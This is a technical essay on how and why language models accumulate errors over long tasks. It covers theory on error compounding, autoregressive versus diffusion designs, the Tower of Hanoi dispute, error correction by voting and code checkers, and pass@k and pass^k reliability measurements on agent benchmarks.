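McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that learning to predict internet text affects models even on tasks with one correct answer. They predicted that a model would do better when that answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable.

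A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, an early model with thinking. One task was to decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. On this task, o1 was 92% accurate for the most probable answers and 47% accurate for the least probable. It often did better than models without thinking, but like them, it was less accurate when the answer was improbable, and it used more tokens in those cases.

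The percentages are out of date, but the effect still matters for classifying errors. An improbable answer can trigger an error, even though a person decoding the message by hand would find it no harder. The evidence against autoregressive generation is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the prediction also depends on the statistics of the training text. A model with a different design could learn the same preferences from that text.

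### Copying an expert

The idea that small errors lead a model into situations unlike its training data is older than large language models. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it to predict the expert's next action, much as pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. A system that learns to drive this way sees only good driving, so if it drifts towards the verge, it has no examples of how to get back.

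Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose that a learner makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the expert's path, and that after one error it gets every later step wrong. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, this means 5 wrong steps out of 100 and 20 out of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that this quadratic growth can occur in a problem with only three states.

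One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. This gives the learner practice in recovering from errors, which behaviour cloning doesn't provide. If an expert could limit the damage from any single error to a few steps, the total damage grows only in proportion to $H$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning itself can do much better than the old bound suggests. Language models train on the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the correct tokens. This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the training is in effect about whole texts. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and that some setting of them matches the expert exactly. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same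 situation, the expected shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner can choose from and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If only the final result counts, $R$ is 1, and the bound is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand. If every step earns a point, $R$ equals $H$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of to its square.

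This is possible because errors can cluster in a few runs. If one ledger in a thousand has a format that no demonstration covered, and the learner fails only on those ledgers, then one run in a thousand fails, however long the ledgers are.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the tasks got longer, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank slightly. Small experiments with language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

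The theorem shows that errors need not grow with length, but it doesn't show that they are rare. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so it would need more than 11 billion demonstrations before the bound guaranteed anything. Human writers also vary in what they do, and Foster and colleagues found that with such experts, quadratic growth can return when every step earns a reward, unless the learner can recover from mistakes.

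### When no available model is a perfect match

Real language models probably can't match human writing exactly, whatever their parameters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the difference between a model's texts and the target texts with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the best available model is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$, ordinary next-token training can produce one at a distance on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length of the text in tokens. For example, if the best distance is 0.0001 and the texts are 1,000 tokens long, the trained model's distance can be about 0.1.

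Every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. Another method avoids it in principle but requires an impractical amount of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, for one simple class of models, no efficient method can come close to eliminating the growth in error with length, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

These results are the best theoretical support for the view that errors grow with length, but the growth comes from combining a limited set of models with a particular kind of training, not from autoregressive generation. Every model in the comparison can write one token at a time, including the much better one that training fails to find. The result about per-token losses doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, because that training uses a different objective.

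### Training with the answer in view

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two things that people often call next-token prediction. A model continues from its own earlier tokens during generation, but in training it predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing.

A perfect next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution of texts while generating one token at a time. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. LeCun's formula describes an imperfect predictor, but it still assumes that the model is nearly always right about the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that software could get the right answer from such a model by checking each step and backtracking after an error.

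They are more concerned that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor at all. Their example is a map of several roads that start at the same town, only one of which leads to a given destination. The model receives a list of the links between towns and must write out the correct route. Each town after the start has only one link leading onward. During training the model is given the correct route so far, so it can predict nearly every town by looking up the next link. It needs the destination only to choose the first road, and the shortcut leaves it with too little guidance to learn that choice.

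When the model has to write a route by itself, it must guess the first turn, and it follows the chosen road to the wrong place. Both a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design, failed on new maps of the same kind as those in training. The task is easy if the model works backwards from the destination, because each town has only one link leading back. Training the model to predict several future towns without seeing the correct ones solved the problem in some settings.

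A checker that backtracks would help this model little, because its second choice of road would be no better informed than its first. With five roads, the model would be right in only about a fifth of its runs, so the failure is not a sporadic error.

### Filling in text in any order

Diffusion language models are the main alternative to autoregressive ones. Masked diffusion models, a common kind, start with a row of blanks and fill in some each round, using all the tokens already in place on either side. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealised version can solve every problem that a transformer can solve by writing intermediate steps. On some problems that split into independent parts, it needs far fewer rounds than the transformer needs steps. A transformer that writes one token at a time can also imitate the diffusion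 process, though inefficiently.

Filling in several blanks at once creates a new source of error. Suppose a two-digit number must be either 19 or 20, with equal probability. The model gives the first digit an even chance of being 1 or 2, and the second an even chance of being 9 or 0. If it draws both in the same round, it draws them independently, so half the results are 10 or 29. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a fixed number of rounds can be enough to generate fluent text of any length in simple artificial languages. But the number of rounds may have to grow in proportion to the sequence's length for the whole sequence to be correct. A long calculation needs the whole sequence to be correct, so the speed advantage may disappear.

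Standard masked diffusion also cannot change a token after filling it in (*Don't Settle Too Early*, 2025), and errors can accumulate from round to round (*Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). Newer methods let a model blank out or replace tokens it has already filled in. In *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026), this raised a masked model's success rate from 70% to 81% on Sudoku and from 76% to 91% on Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

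The published Sudoku results in *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* seem to give strong evidence for diffusion:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, greedy | 14.6% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 92.0% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| Spherical Brownian diffusion | 99.1% | 96.7% | 83.4% |

However, filling in the cells from left to right is a poor way to solve a Sudoku. A person starts with the cells that have only one possible digit, wherever they are. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that another autoregressive model solved 9.7% of easy puzzles without a learned order for filling in the cells and 87.2% with one. Most of the difference in Sudoku may therefore come from the order, and a model can choose a good order while still writing one token at a time.

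Generating tokens in any order can even be a disadvantage on ordinary reasoning problems. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared diffusion models writing in any order with the same models writing strictly from left to right, so size and training were the same. The two methods did about equally well with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, left-to-right writing solved more problems, including most of those solved by writing in any order.

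Generating text left to right is a weakness when a model must give its answer before its reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), the autoregressive model Qwen lost up to 67% of its accuracy when told to answer first, while the diffusion model LLaDA lost only 4%. LLaDA could leave the answer blank until it had filled in the reasoning. An autoregressive model with thinking enabled avoids the problem by reasoning before it writes the visible answer.

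### Longer tasks and whole-answer scores

Diffusion models have done much worse than autoregressive models on long agent tasks. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding et al., 2026) compared four diffusion models with two autoregressive models of similar size. The tasks were household chores, science experiments and navigation in simulated worlds, with up to 30 actions each. The best diffusion model, LLaDA, completed 7.5% of tasks on average, compared with 45.0% for Qwen and 31.8% for Ministral. The diffusion models often repeated the same failed action. They completed no tasks in a separate test of tool use over several turns.

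The models had different training data, so we can't attribute the gap to the way they generate text. The results do show that the ability to revise a reply isn't enough. An agent has to send each action before it sees the result, and later rounds of diffusion can't reverse a payment it has already sent. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that practical diffusion models often write long documents one block at a time from left to right, so they still generate text partly in sequence.

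By contrast, *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) found that diffusion models did better than models that generate one token at a time on the planning puzzles Sudoku and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). But the models also differed in size and training, and the paper warns against treating the comparison as a causal test.

Energy-based models, which LeCun has worked on for decades, instead give a candidate answer a single number, its energy, which should be low when the answer fits the question. They generate an answer by searching for one with low energy. In principle, a wrong total at the fifty-eighth figure would raise the energy of the whole column, and the search could correct it.

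This works only if low energy means a correct answer. In an arithmetic experiment in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026), the correlation between final energy and error size was only 0.073, so energy accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in error size. An energy-based model can also be autoregressive, writing from left to right. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) presents its design alongside other autoregressive ones.

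No 2026 study appears to have compared these designs on state tracking or long procedures while holding size and training equal. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained one model of each kind on identical data, with the same dimensions and number of training steps, but it measured the fluency and variety of their text.

To compare the two designs fairly, researchers must also choose whether to match the models on training computation or on how well they predict text. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training computation to predict text equally well, but puts the figure much lower. Matching computation would therefore favour the autoregressive model, while matching prediction quality would give the diffusion model more training.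 Researchers could run both comparisons on flip-flop strings and running sums, where a program can check every step. The claim about design would gain support if, in both comparisons, the diffusion model's per-step error rate stayed level as the task grew longer and the autoregressive model's rose.

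## Correcting errors by voting and checking

Computer memory and phone lines often corrupt individual bits, but users rarely notice because error-correcting codes repair the damage. A system built around a language model can also correct errors after they happen, by running a step several times and comparing the answers or by checking each answer another way. The best-known test of this idea used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle already at the centre of a dispute about why models fail at long tasks.

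### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $D$ disks, the player moves the top $D-1$ to the second peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the other $D-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is $2^D-1$. Eight disks take 255 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

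In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this puzzle and three others. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point their reasoning also started to get shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger puzzles.

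Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only about twelve disks, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long. When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

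The output limit can't explain most of the failures. As Lawsen concedes, accuracy collapsed well before the models reached that limit, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

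Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues originally counted these cases as failures. They later dropped them, noting that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of the solution was not the main difficulty.

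Occasional slips can look like a failure to reason. A model that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found abrupt drops on nine puzzles with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and argues that genuine reasoning would fail gradually. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a small, constant slip rate also produces an abrupt drop, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

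A constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always got through the 31 moves for five disks, yet it could fail before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten. Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles at temperature zero, but 18% of them with sampling. The models' execution was clearly unreliable, but the failures don't show that they couldn't work out the method.

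### One move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent slips and set aside the question of reasoning. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model must move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the new position, and the software passes both to the next call. Because nothing else carries over, the context stays short. In tests of single moves, error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

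The software collects answers to the same prompt until one of them has three more votes than any other. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the model wrongly assumed it could move a disk from underneath another. It then found three legal moves where the procedure allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

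The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking. Larger models with thinking would have cost thousands of dollars more for the full run.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence had $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times as likely. This is true of every winning sequence, so

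$$\frac{P(\text{wrong wins})}{P(\text{right wins})} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$$

The two probabilities add up to one, which gives

$$P(\text{right wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the task has $s$ steps, all with the same $p$ and independent errors, the chance of getting every step right is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies this to 20 disks, with $p = 0.999$ and $s = 1{,}048{,}575$.

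| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

The chance of a perfect run still falls exponentially with the number of steps, as in LeCun's formula. But each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion moves. Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

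Less accurate models need many more votes. The next table shows what it would take to have a 95% chance of solving 20 disks.

| Accuracy of each vote | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting also works much better on single moves than on long blocks. Two 1,000-move answers agree only if every move matches, and at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any answer of that length is entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about twice as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 about 17,000 times as much.

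### When errors coincide

The derivation requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. If a model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right move wins 23% of votes when a lead of three is needed and only 2% when a lead of ten is needed. Voting can therefore correct sporadic errors, such as the slip at the fifty-eighth figure, but it makes systematic errors look more certain. It would not help with the German invoice, which the model misread every time.

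Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it never got the same move wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence that its errors rarely recur. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each set of answers would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a 25% chance of recurring, there would be a 6% chance of no repeats.

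In the much larger full run, errors did coincide. If every move had been equally difficult, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. There were many more such moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers improved average accuracy slightly, but it mattered more that this removed many of the shared errors.

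Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues saw no reason why a few moves were so much harder than others, but the two wrong answers they published for this move contain the same misreading. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In both answers, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, although disk 2 was on top. The model wrote the new position differently each time, so the software counted the two as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes this way may have helped the right answer win.

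### Harder steps and less tidy tasks

MAKER had advantages that most work doesn't offer. The researchers supplied the plan, each step was tiny, and two correct answers always matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version, in which models split the problem themselves and voted on the split and the results. It got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of six-digit ones, though multiplication still has a single correct answer that is easy to compare.

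*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on another puzzle with a known method, Checkers Jumping. A row of $n$ red checkers and a row of $n$ blue ones have to swap places by sliding into the gap between them or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, so 13 checkers of each colour need only 195. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle, with 50 runs per entry.

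| Checkers of each colour | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, so voting could work. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. One such move ruins the run, however many votes the system collects. Most of the errors came from copying a long row of identical letters, where o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker and GPT-5.2 to add a blue one. This resembles the counting failures that Dai and Fan found. Numbering the checkers might prevent these errors, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

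Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and takes a vote among the rest. The earlier start can help because a model that gets a move wrong when it starts from a position may get it right when it reaches that position from an earlier one. For 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. LEAD can still fail if all the single-move samples contain the same mistake. This happened often enough on the largest puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé had to change how they sampled the answers.

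In office work, even small steps can have much higher error rates. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) reports a pilot with 40 tax cases, in which accuracy was 72% with one way of dividing up the work and 83% with another. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance. Both figures are well below the 99.9% at which a lead of three was enough.

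*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates how much shared errors limit voting when a language model gets a ledger transaction wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between repeated answers. The paper assumes that some failures affect every answer at once, so voting can't reduce the error rate below about 0.7%, however many answers there are. At that rate, a ledger of 400 transactions would be free of errors only about 7% of the time.

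### Asking different models

A different model may avoid a mistake that one model keeps making. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and other models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that combining them would help. But on questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, most models failed the same version of one puzzle.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

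A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $N$ voters, they are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem with a correlation of 0.3, which count as only 2.6. Even an unlimited number of attempts would count as only $1/\rho$, or 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not help.

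Voting is also difficult when correct answers can take many forms. Two working programs rarely have identical text. In *DIANOIA* (2026), a vote among five attempts raised the score on a set of short programming problems by only two percentage points. Running the programs gave much better information about which to keep.

### Checking by code

Checking answers with a program can work even if the model only sometimes produces the right one. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time, voting will usually choose a wrong move. With a perfect checker, the system can keep asking until an answer passes, which takes 2.5 attempts on average.

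For the Tower of Hanoi, Utsho and colleagues describe a checker that needs only a few lines of code. It confirms that the starting peg isn't empty, that the disk the model names is on top, and that the disk won't land on a smaller one. It would have rejected both wrong answers at move 10,241. For the running total, a program could subtract the previous total from the new one and compare the difference with the figure that should have been added.

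A checker catches only the errors its rules cover. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair did worse than one copy working in short stages. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. A legality check would have passed the legal moves, so the software would also have to measure progress or limit the number of moves.

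Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest form of this method. They accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so they reject a proof if a sporadic error makes any step invalid. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended. Outside mathematics and programming, complete rules are rarely available. A program can check that an invoice adds up, but it may not be able to tell whether the cost belongs under travel or entertainment.

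### Review by a model

A system can ask another model to check the work, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the first model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provides about as much information as two independent votes. Letting the models discuss the answer can make the result worse. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) found that some models persuaded others to vote for wrong answers, and that longer discussions tended to drift away from the problem.

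A model can also review its own work. Sinha and colleagues found little lasting benefit from this in the running-sum task, and Shojaee and colleagues found that on hard puzzles models often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of their thinking on it. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested ten models and found that the length of task a model could complete was only partly related to how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long tasks.

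Review can increase the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of steps wrong, and its review corrects 80% of those errors but also makes 0.5% of the correct steps wrong. The review removes 8 errors in every 10,000 steps and adds about 50, so the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. To find out whether review helps, a tester has to measure both how often it spoils correct steps and how often it catches planted errors.

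## What repeated runs of the same task show

Before their million-move run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 moves twice to see whether it would repeat its errors. Published scores rarely include such a check. A typical leaderboard gives only the share of tasks a model completes in a single run, which mixes capability with reliability. Researchers can separate the two by running each task several times and reporting two measures, pass@k and pass^k.

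### At least once, or every time

pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If every run has the same, independent probability of success $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With one run, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As the number of runs, $k$, grows, pass@k rises towards 100% on any task the model can do at all, so it measures capability. pass^k falls towards zero on any task the model sometimes fails, so it measures reliability.

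Testers don't know $p$. They run the task $n$ times, count $c$ successes, and work out what would happen if they picked $k$ of those runs at random:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose a model succeeds in five runs out of six, so pass@1 is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Since only one run failed, every group of four contains a success, and pass@4 is 100%. In five of the 15 groups, all four runs succeeded, so pass^4 is 33%.

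Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48% instead, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. If the true success rate is 90%, the true pass^4 is 66%. Over many sets of six runs, counting groups averages the correct 66%, while the shortcut averages 72%. For a single task, counting groups in six runs can only give 100%, 33%, 7% or 0%, so researchers average the results over many tasks.

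Models with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose two models each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^4 is $0.9^4$, or 66%, and its pass@4 is 99.99%. The second succeeds in every run on 90% of tasks and fails every run on the rest, so both measures are 90%. Any other model with the same average has a pass^4 between 66% and 90%.

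The first model is more useful if a program can check the result, because a second attempt nearly always succeeds. If nobody can check the result, the second model is more useful as long as someone can recognise the tasks it never completes. They can give those tasks to a person and trust the model with the rest.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The measure for repeated success comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents served simulated customers under a written policy. A program then compared the final database with the correct one. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, credits τ-bench with the measure and traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on evaluating code. Each measure suits the kind of work it was first used for. A programmer can run several versions of a program and keep one that works, but a customer whose refund goes to the wrong account isn't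 helped by other runs that would have sent it to the right one.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to everyday requests, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. They based 100 tasks on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants and gave each task a set of realistic files, some outdated or contradictory. They tested 19 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions) and at three thinking settings, running each task three times in every combination. They left out one pairing of model and harness, so there were 84,600 runs in all. Agents passed 42.9% of the runs. They passed at least one run in 59.9% of the groups of three, and all three in 26.5%.

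Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The agents changed hotel bookings, updated insurance claims and handled requests to an IT desk, and a program checked whether they had changed the right records and no others. The table compares these results with coding runs from *Confident and Wrong*, which used 50 tasks. Its last column shows how often a model would succeed on every run of a task if all its tasks were equally hard for it.

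| Test and model | Runs of each task | Average success | Success every time | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |
| *Confident and Wrong*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5 | 65% | 54% | 12% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.002% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

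Every model succeeded consistently on far more tasks than the last column predicts, so each has a set of tasks that it nearly always completes. The size of that set varies a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5 was 9 percentage points ahead of Kimi-K3 on a single run but 30 points ahead over 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so on more than three-quarters of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

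A model that fails a task in every run is also consistent. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so the model solved each task in either all three runs or none.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as success. In one task from Koc and colleagues, an agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs (98%) but passed 220 (26%). In 518 runs, they failed only because the answer did not name the required files.

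Grading errors can also make results vary between runs. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, one requirement at a time. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Some of the agent's apparent lapses may therefore be grading errors.

### Humanity's First Exam

Long agent tasks are hard, so any failure on them could be due to difficulty. Humanity's First Exam uses questions most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts about models' elementary mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

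The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question, which at least one model also had to get wrong. Four people answered the original question in each of 315 candidate families, using only pen and paper, and were right 80.3% of the time. The team dropped a family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its original question, or if its wording, pictures or answers were unclear. This left 136 families for the final exam. People had answered the original questions in these families correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

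The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt, so the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The team removed questions that people found hard and kept ones that models failed, although most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written. Each person answered only once, so pass^4 can't be calculated for people.

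Each model answered every question six times, without tools. For each family of four questions, Kelly and colleagues multiplied the four pass^4 scores to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this family measure, give or take 4.3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points lower on the family measure.

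The results for individual questions show what kind of error each model makes.

| Model and thinking setting | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
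| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 96.9% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, highest | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 (solving a question at least once in four attempts) and pass^4 (solving it every time) are only 0.4 points apart. The figures imply that about a dozen questions, which it failed in all or nearly all of its six runs, produced almost all of its wrong answers, so its remaining errors on this exam are systematic. Its family score is lower than its single-attempt score mainly because those questions are spread over about ten families, and failing one question is enough to fail a family. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap between pass@4 and pass^4 is 31 points. The even split between questions that models always failed and questions that they sometimes failed is an average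 over models that differ this much.

More thinking made GPT-6.2 Astra more reliable without making it more capable. Its pass@4 was 97.9% at both the lowest and highest thinking settings, but its pass^4 rose by nearly seven points. It used an average of 14 tokens of thinking at the lowest setting and only 204 at the highest. Some models gained more, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose pass^4 rose from 71.4% to 89.2%. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from using more than ten times as many tokens.

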